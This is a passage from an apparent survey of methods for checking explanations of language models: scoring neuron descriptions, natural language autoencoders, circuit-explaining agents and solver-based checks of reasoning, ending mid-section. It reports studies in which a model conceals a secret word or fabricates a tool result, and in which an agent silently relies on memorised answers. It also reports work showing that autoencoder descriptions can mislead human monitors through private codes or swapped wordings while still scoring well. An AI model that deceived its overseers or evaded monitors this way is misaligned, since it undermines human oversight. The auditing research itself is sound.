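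Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act, but they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If so, people still need a way to recognise unfaithful explanations. By planting a model's reasons, researchers can measure how often a test misjudges explanations and discard the tests that fail.

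## Scoring written descriptions of neurons and activations

Researchers can compare a description of one of a model's internal parts with a record of what that part does, whereas they cannot look up the true reason for a model's answer. If a neuron's description is "fires on dog names", a program can run many texts through the model, record the neuron's activity at each word, and check whether it rises at dog names and nowhere else. However, some common scores hardly fall when a description covers twice as many words as it should, and newer tools that describe thousands of activation values at once can score well even when their descriptions contain false claims.

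### From a description to a score

Suppose the neuron in fact responds to the names of all pets. On six words, its recorded activity and the activity that "fires on dog names" predicts would be:

| | Rex | Fido | Whiskers | table | ran | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Predicted** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.71. The description "fires on pet names" would predict every value correctly and score 1.

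Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this comparison in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity at each word of a text, and the correlation between predicted and real activity is now called the simulation score. The team, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2, and released the results with a warning that the descriptions were imperfect.

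A description can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers most of the text that activates the feature, but low precision because much of the text it covers doesn't activate the feature. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall. According to EleutherAI, the simulation score is biased towards recall, so it rates broad descriptions too highly.

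### Missing labels and extra labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that 19 published evaluation methods all compare two lists of numbers, one for the neuron's activity on each input and one for how far the described concept is present in that input. Within this shared framework, called NeuronEval, the methods differ in the formula that compares the lists, the inputs they use, whether they analyze whole inputs or single words and pixels, and who or what decides whether a concept is present.

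A common way to score a description of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because people never see the other inputs. For a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs, the description "animals" would get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests that any score should pass. Both start from the correct list of inputs that contain the concept. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A score passes each test if it falls after the change.

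Suppose that 10 of 1,000 words are pet names, five of them dog names, and that the neuron is active on exactly those 10. Another 10 words are names of people.

| Score | "Pet names" (correct) | "Dog names" (too narrow) | "Names" (too broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | **1** |
| Precision | 1 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | **0.995** | **0.990** |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
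| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The numbers in bold are good scores that bad descriptions received. Accuracy hardly changes because 980 of the 1,000 words are not names, and every description is correct about those. Intersection over union is the number of words that are both active and described, divided by the number that are either, so it penalises descriptions that include inactive words or miss active ones.

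Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. Five passed:

- **Correlation** (the ordinary Pearson kind)
- **Cosine similarity**, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them
- **Intersection over union**
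- **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- **AUPRC**, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall

Most failures occurred because the concept was rare, as in the table. Every score except recall passed the idealised Extra Labels test on neurons active for more than a tenth of inputs. But many internal features are active far less often, and some methods are designed to make features activate rarely.

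The simulation score uses correlation, which passes, but Bills and colleagues calculated it on a sample that mixed random inputs with the ones that activated the neuron most. When half the sample came from the strongest inputs, correlation failed the Extra Labels test, falling for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. The example shows why, since a random sample of 25 of the 1,000 words contains none of the 10 people's names about 78% of the time, and then nothing in the sample counts against the description "names". The bias that EleutherAI describes therefore comes from the choice of inputs. An evaluator can remove it by sampling uniformly, but a rare feature then requires many more inputs.

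Methods that generate new inputs from the description have the opposite bias. If a program uses an image generator to make pictures of dogs and checks that the neuron responds, it won't detect that the neuron also responds to cats.

In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives a value near 0. Correlation had the highest result at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, although cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activity. Recall reached 0.672, and correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.661.

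Even the best of these scores only test a claim about which inputs activate a neuron. They don't measure how the neuron affects the model's output. Like AXE, they also reward a description of anything that reliably accompanies the true cause. If every pet name in the test data stood next to the word "vet", for example, the description "words next to 'vet'" would score well for a neuron that responds to pet names.

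### Rebuilding an activation from text

A neuron's activity is a single number, but the activation of a whole layer is a list of thousands of numbers for each word the model reads. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn such a list into a few paragraphs of English. This is one of the tools that did not help predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. It works as follows:

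1. The target model reads a text, and a program records the activation *h* at one layer.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model adapted to receive *h* in place of a word, writes a description *z*.
3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off after the same layer, reads only *z* and produces an estimate *R*(*z*) of the activation.

Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate as close as possible to the original:

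error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require readable English. Simple copies of the target model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, with a penalty for drifting from the verbaliser's earlier style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

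The descriptions can help researchers find faults in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, in one case Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

The researchers also tested whether the content of a description is related to the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house"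 about half the time.

But descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes, treat these as hypotheses, and check them with other methods.

### How a false description can score well

A text only has to identify an activation for a reconstructor to rebuild it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description which says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower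 the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from the original activation *h*.

The couplet experiment looks like a counterexample because changing a few words changed both the reconstruction and the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word "mouse" only directs the reconstructor to a different activation. The evidence that this activation influences the rhyme came from intervening in the model and reading its output, not from the reconstruction score.

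Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score is sensitive to truth. However, the trend was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Claims close to the text's subject evidently help the reconstructor even when they are false. The rate of false claims also stayed flat during training, so in practice the objective did little to reduce them.

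Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. Let *V* be the verbaliser and *σ* any reversible rewriting of its texts, such as swapping "approve" and "refuse" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

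*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

The reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but a human reader now learns the opposite of what the original text said about each application. The proof shows that misleading text can score highly, but not that training usually produces such text. Denamganaï leaves open whether the score and readability tend to rise together in practice.

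At least one experiment suggests that implausible descriptions can score almost as well as more plausible ones on fraction of variance explained (FVE). Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder that started out writing implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but judges considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

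### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much single claims contribute to the score. The audit changes one claim in a description to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and runs the reconstructor again. If *r* is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then the effect of a claim is:

effect = *r*(description) − *r*(description with the claim flipped)

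Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this effect exceeds a small threshold. On a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That share ranged from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on the threshold. Rewording a description hardly affected the score, but masking its content words made the score drop sharply. The score therefore depends mostly on the general subject of the text and very little on the details.

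The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses content that is in the activation. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation contained a certain topic, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. An ungrounded claim can also be true, but the activation seems to contain few of the details. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read facts directly from the activation, were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject, so a verbaliser that writes specific claims has to guess many of them.

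Dingeto found a different fault in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto confirmed this by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

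It is less clear that private codes are a problem in released autoencoders. Denamganaï made a similar swap between the autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. An outside reconstructor recovered activations from Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, but it did worse than Gemma's own reconstructor on Gemma's descriptions.

### Choosing the true account

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader distinguish true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations per model, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions, each with one or two details changed. Various readers then had to rank the true account above the false ones.

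A reader might identify the true account from its wording alone, so Denamganaï first measured each reader's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. As with NSG, the gain is the improvement over that score divided by the largest possible improvement.

A language model gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma from reading the autoencoder's description, compared with 92% to 100% from reading the conversation itself. Descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, a task on which readers of the description or the activation gained 58% to 74% for Qwen. These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument, since training rewards a description for identifying an activation but never for ruling out a false account of it.

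An auditor who has the conversation doesn't need a description to check what it was about, so it is more important to test whether descriptions reveal facts that the conversation does not. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A probe could detect this from the activations of both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of this information from them.

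### Auditing tasks and the effects of long training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble the work of an auditor, using Qwen3-8B as the target model:

- **Latent knowledge.** The auditor has to work out the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question. The activations therefore contain information that the model does not report when asked.
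- **Influence of a hint.** In 30 multiple-choice questions, a black square marks the correct option. In the next one it marks a wrong option. When Qwen answers wrongly, a judge reads the description and estimates whether the square was to blame. Asking the question again without the square supplies the answer key.
- **Fabrication.** Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool and invents one instead. A judge looks for phrases in the description such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time, but results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

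They also asked whether descriptions revealed a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, a concept that they had injected into the activations, or the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. They tracked the results over 500 rounds of training:

| Test | First 100 rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word, injected concept | Improved | Kept improving for most of training |
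| Influence of a hint, age of blog author | Improved | No further improvement |
| Mathematical method, period of book | Improved | Declined |

The reconstruction score rose throughout, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have made the descriptions worse for some purposes. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose information useful to an auditor as they gain information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

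A description can help the reconstructor without explaining anything by quoting the input. A variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions copied an average of 11.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant.

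Bazzani and Mossing think that, in the hint test, activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this for two other models, where the activations contained the information but the text did not include it.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct way to reduce false claims is to reward true ones. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare each description with the text and with likely continuations of it, and added the result to the training objective. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with gift cards from Cornell as prizes. The standard verbaliser placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the verbaliser trained with the added objective mentioned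 an academic event, "likely university setting".

Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better. It substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text with only a small increase in vagueness, although descriptions became less likely to reveal injected concepts. Bazzani and Mossing combined this with activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions in the text, and the result beat the standard autoencoder on most tests. But the judge can only check claims about the text, so claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor cannot check by reading the conversation, are neither rewarded nor penalized.

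Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward rose because the verbaliser rearranged its sentences, but an independent audit found no improvement. Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, changes the target model instead. While the target model is being trained, small additional classifiers have to read chosen facts from its activations, which forces the model to keep those facts easy to read.

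In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, the share of stated words that occurred in the text rose from 6% to 44%. That is still less than half, so Dingeto recommends checking a description against a newly trained probe. Even when an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, the figure was 51%, no better than guessing.

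The protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and it requires access to the model's training. The probe also shows only that the model stores a fact. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a description confirmed by the probe may still be irrelevant to what the model does.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check for this last problem. They would separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role, and test the second part by editing it, as in the couplet experiment. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support the claim, and the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as expected under the edited claim. Nobody has yet reported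 how well this works on a large set of claims.

### Agents that explain whole circuits

Some automated systems try to explain circuits, which are groups of model components that together carry out one task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

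In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives a known circuit, designs experiments on each component, describes its role, and groups components with similar roles. They compared the results with published human analyses of six circuits, using GPT-5 to match the descriptions. Both the agent and a simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments, appeared competitive with the human experts.

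Haklay and colleagues then found that some of the published explanations were incomplete or doubtful, which made the comparison less trustworthy. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the preceding word. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, and on 150 ordinary texts, the preceding word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published explanation.

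Claude had also memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, it listed individual heads and their published roles without running any experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering that circuit. During the analysis, Claude never indicated that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, so a reader of the output would probably not have noticed the memorisation.

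To test how much the Claude agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance dropped sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent did use the evidence. Performance hardly changed when the proportion was lower, which could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

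Their alternative needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. A program swaps the weights that determine where each head looks (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). After each swap, it measures how far the model's predictions for the next word have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

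distance between two heads = ½ (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is the average of (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

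| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent scored better than chance but worse than the experts on this measure, a result less favorable to the agent than the comparison with published explanations. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M, where there was no clear relationship. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. The method scores only the groups, not their descriptions, so a group of heads that copy names would get the same score if the agent had written that they copy dates.

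Testing the descriptions themselves requires circuits whose workings are known but unpublished. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) takes such circuits from small models that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. One program, for instance, calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program shows what each component should do. The benchmark has 84 such circuits with 163 components, and it leaves out the Mary and John task because of the risk of memorisation.

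One study tested an agent that forms a hypothesis about each component, checks it by intervening in the model, and revises it if the check fails. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Its written descriptions were weaker, scoring 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 with Claude and 0.59 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best result. The initial hypotheses were usually well grounded in the agent's observations, and more failures came from incomplete test plans or code that did not run.

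These circuits have fewer than two components on average, so they are much simpler than those of an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Using Claude, the agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly, but the reference was again a published analysis.

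## Checking the logic of written reasoning with a solver

Once a program has translated the steps of a chain of thought into formulas, a solver can test whether they follow from one another. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a system from Amazon Web Services and the University of Pennsylvania, does this for ordinary English. It accepted between 15% and 45% of the chains of thought on three sets of questions, and most of those it accepted ended in a correct answer. But the translation can be wrong, and a language model supplies many of the premises, so passing the check is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

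### How VeriCoT checks each step

VeriCoT receives a question, any documents that come with it, and a chain of thought divided into steps. It keeps a growing set of accepted formulas, *K*, which is empty at the start, and handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula *F*, written in a standard input language for solvers.
2. The solver, Z3, tests whether *K* contradicts *F*.
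3. If not, the solver tests whether *K* entails *F*. If it does, *F* joins *K*.
4. If *K* neither contradicts nor entails *F*, a language model looks for missing premises *P* in the question, the documents or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with *K*, and tests whether *K* and *P* together entail *F*.
5. As an optional extra, a language model judges the premises. It checks whether the documents support the premises supposedly taken from them and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable.

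A step can fail in three ways, where ⊨ means "entails":

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | *K* ⊨ not *F*: the accepted formulas rule the step out |
| **Ungrounded** | *K* and *P* together do not entail *F*: VeriCoT found no sufficient premises |
| **Untranslatable** | The language model could not write an adequate formula, even after several attempts |

A chain of thought passes only if every step does.

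### Charlie's benefit claim

Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure by asking whether Charlie, a boy born in 2005 who lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document states that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

| Step in the chain of thought | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
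| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third follows because everyone 18 or younger is under 21, and the fourth follows from the first three.

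Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had wrongly put Charlie's age at "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about age. By their own definitions, it should report the step as ungrounded instead. The premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18. If he were 14, the premise and the step would both be true, so they don't contradict each other. If he were 17, the premise would be true and the step false, so the premise doesn't entail the step.

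It is also false, since anyone born in 2005 is 17 or 18 during 2023. But the solver could find the contradiction only if it also had the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one. The later conference version, *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026), still contains the remark. VeriCoT would reject the step under either label, but a reader will look for an error if the label is "contradiction" and for missing support if it is "ungrounded".

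### Contradictions within a chain of thought

The label also depends on the order of the tests, because VeriCoT checks for contradictions before it fetches new premises. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a puzzle in which the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. One reasoning step stated that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The puzzle contradicts this, but VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded. The earlier step had not needed the fact about the rabbit, so that fact was not yet in *K* when the solver tested for contradictions. To find every conflict with a document, a program would have to translate the whole document first.

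When two steps conflict, VeriCoT keeps the earlier one and flags the later one. Suppose an explanation of the loan refusal states that the model refuses all applications from postcode 4411 and then that it approves some of them. If VeriCoT has accepted the first statement, it will flag the second. If the order were reversed, it would instead flag the statement that the model refuses them all. A contradiction error is therefore evidence that two statements conflict, but not that the flagged one is false.

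The solver can miss a contradiction if the translation uses different symbols for the same idea. For example, if "refuses" and "turns down" become separate symbols, the solver will not detect the conflict between "the model refuses this application" and "the model does not turn down this application". VeriCoT reduces this risk by giving the translator the existing symbols and adding new ones only when those are insufficient.

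### What a pass and a failure reveal

Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to write the chains of thought and to do all of VeriCoT's language work. They tested VeriCoT on artificial puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about US tax law (LegalBench-SARA). The pass rate is the share of chains that VeriCoT accepts. Precision is the share of accepted chains with a correct final answer, and task accuracy is the share of all chains with a correct final answer.

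| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Pass rate | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Precision | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Task accuracy | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among rejected chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. On the tax questions, for example, 13.2% of all chains passed and had a correct answer. VeriCoT rejected 84.8% of all chains, including 66.8% that had a correct answer, so about 79% of the rejected chains (66.8 / 84.8) had a correct answer.

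If an office used VeriCoT to screen 1,000 such tax answers, it would accept about 152, of which about 20 would be wrong. The other 848 would still need human review. If the office discarded them instead, it would lose about 668 correct answers. So VeriCoT could reduce the number of answers people review, but failing its check is a poor reason to reject an answer automatically.

Passing the solver's check is a much better sign of a correct answer on the puzzles than on the other questions. On ProofWriter, 94% of accepted chains had correct answers, compared with 61% of rejected ones. On BioASQ, the figures were 84% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because only about 86 chains passed.

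These figures don't measure how well VeriCoT finds bad reasoning. Precision counts correct answers, and bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. If a chain of thought gave Charlie's age as at most 15, it would still correctly conclude that he qualifies. A valid argument can also lead to a wrong answer if a premise is false. Measuring how often VeriCoT catches faulty steps requires steps that people have already labelled as sound or unsound.

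Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) built such a dataset and used it to compare several methods. Language models that simply read each step detected unsound ones fairly well, while symbolic methods did worse. Their combined system, VANESSA, came closer to the language models. Sadeddine and Suchanek still argue for transparent methods, because a person can inspect a formula and a proof but not how a language model reached its verdict.

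### Repairing explanations with a theorem prover

An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, also tries to repair the arguments that fail. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, applied it to explanations of why one sentence follows from another. For example, "a woman is playing the violin" entails "a woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument.

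In Explanation-Refiner, a language model translates the two sentences and the explanation into formulas and drafts a proof. Isabelle, a theorem prover, then checks the proof line by line. If a line fails, the language model uses the error message, the failed line and the explanatory sentences involved to rewrite the explanation. The cycle runs up to ten times. The system also removes explanatory sentences that the proof doesn't need.

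The successor, Faithful-Refiner, appears in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025). It analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it, and Isabelle can use several automatic provers to search for a proof. If they find none, a language model lists the logical relations in the explanation and plans smaller steps from them, which the provers try to prove one at a time.

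In one example, a man and a woman are described as sitting on a park bench, and the explanation that they are at the park is supposed to show that there are people outside. The provers confirmed that there was a man and a woman but could not prove that they were outside, because no premise stated that people in a park are outside. The failed step shows where the explanation needs another sentence.

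The table shows the percentage of explanations that each system could prove valid, before and after repair. The e-SNLI explanations have one sentence each and describe everyday scenes. QASC and WorldTree contain science questions, with explanations of about two sentences in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree.

| System | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
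| Explanation-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

The first number in each pair matters most for screening because it describes the explanation as submitted. The second measures how well the system can write a valid replacement.

A proof can fail because the explanation is invalid, because the translation is wrong, or because the prover didn't find a proof that exists, so a low initial score doesn't show that the original explanations were bad. The quality of the translation makes a large difference. When Quan and colleagues ran Explanation-Refiner with Llama 2 70B in every role, only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations ended up valid. The share was 65% when GPT-4 did the translation and Llama did the rest.

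Explanations that were logically valid after repair could still contain false statements. Quan and colleagues had people check the repaired explanations and found such statements, mostly overgeneralisations, in about 2% of those for QASC. One was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. Some repaired explanations for WorldTree were valid only because they repeated what they were supposed to explain.

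VeriCoT can also return the errors it finds to the model and ask for a new chain of thought. In Feng and colleagues' basic version, the pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on the tax questions. The feedback mostly helped the model write arguments that pass, and task accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 percentage points on BioASQ and 1.4 on the tax questions.

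### Translation errors that a solver cannot detect

A solver or prover can reject a formula with a missing bracket, but it can't detect that a well-formed formula differs in meaning from the sentence it was translated from. Papers on autoformalisation often call a translation "faithful" if it preserves the meaning of the text. Whether the text is a faithful explanation of the model is a separate question, so "accurate" is a clearer word for such a translation.

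Quan and colleagues' results suggest that the number of explanations a solver can prove is a poor measure of how accurately they were translated into logic. Their system, Faithful-Refiner, has a component that corrects quantifiers, the parts of a formula that express "all" or "some". When they removed it from the DeepSeek-V3 version, the system proved about as many explanations as before (96%, 93% and 70% on the three datasets). But in a manual check of 100 translated problems, the share with quantifier errors rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, to 16% for e-SNLI, 35% for QASC and 38% for WorldTree.

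The correction compares quantifiers with knowledge of the real world, so it can hide errors in an explanation. If an explanation wrongly states that all animals are mammals, the translator may change "all" to "some". This helps produce a true explanation, but a program that screens explanations should keep the error so that it can report it.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in mathematics. It used 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and a language model invalidated each step with a small change. An accurate translator should produce a provable formula from the original step and a refutable one from the changed step. If the formula from the changed step is provable, the translator has silently corrected the error.

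In one case, the original step started from 3ˣ = 5 and correctly arrived at 45, and the changed version had 51 instead. The translator Kimina correctly declared *x* a real number in the original step, but declared it a natural number in the changed one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises were contradictory, and the changed step became provable because contradictory premises entail everything. Faithful-Refiner includes a test that would catch such a case. It runs the provers to try to derive a falsehood from the premises, and if they succeed, the premises contradict each other.

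Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised translators, and all of them often corrected errors silently. Of the four, Goedel best preserved valid steps but generally also corrected the most errors. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less, probably because developers train specialised translators to produce provable statements. The benchmark gives only a lower bound on inaccuracy, because a translator could get a perfect score by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1".

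VeriCoT's published examples contain a similar problem. In the mouse puzzle, the last step of the original chain concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, because it is big and big things visit the rabbit. The 2026 version of the paper gives this translation:

(the mouse is big, and everything big visits the rabbit) → the mouse visits the rabbit

This formula is always true, even if the mouse is small and never visits anyone, so it passed without any support from the earlier steps. The sentence it was meant to represent, however, makes a definite claim about the mouse. VeriCoT still rejected the chain because of the false claim about eating, and the translation of the revised chain includes the claim that the mouse visits the rabbit.

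In another example, a contradiction disappeared from the solver's view without disappearing from the argument. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. Feng and colleagues report that VeriCoT rejected the first chain of thought and accepted a revised one, which relies on these four statements:

- Every molecule that can enter a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass).
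- Every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.
- Every macromolecule can enter a Cx43 channel.
- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels, and at least one exists.

The four statements can all be true only if there are no macromolecules, because any macromolecule would have to weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and at most 1,000. The solver has no premise that macromolecules exist, so it finds the statements consistent. The first chain failed because it included the statement that a therapeutic macromolecule *can* enter a hemichannel, which implies that one exists. Adding the premise "at least one macromolecule exists" would make the revised chain fail too.

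Translating the reasoning twice can reveal translation errors. *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step into a formula once directly and once after restating it in stricter language, then flags steps where the two formulas are incompatible. This helps separate translation errors from reasoning errors, although both translations can contain the same mistake.

### Premises invented to rescue a step

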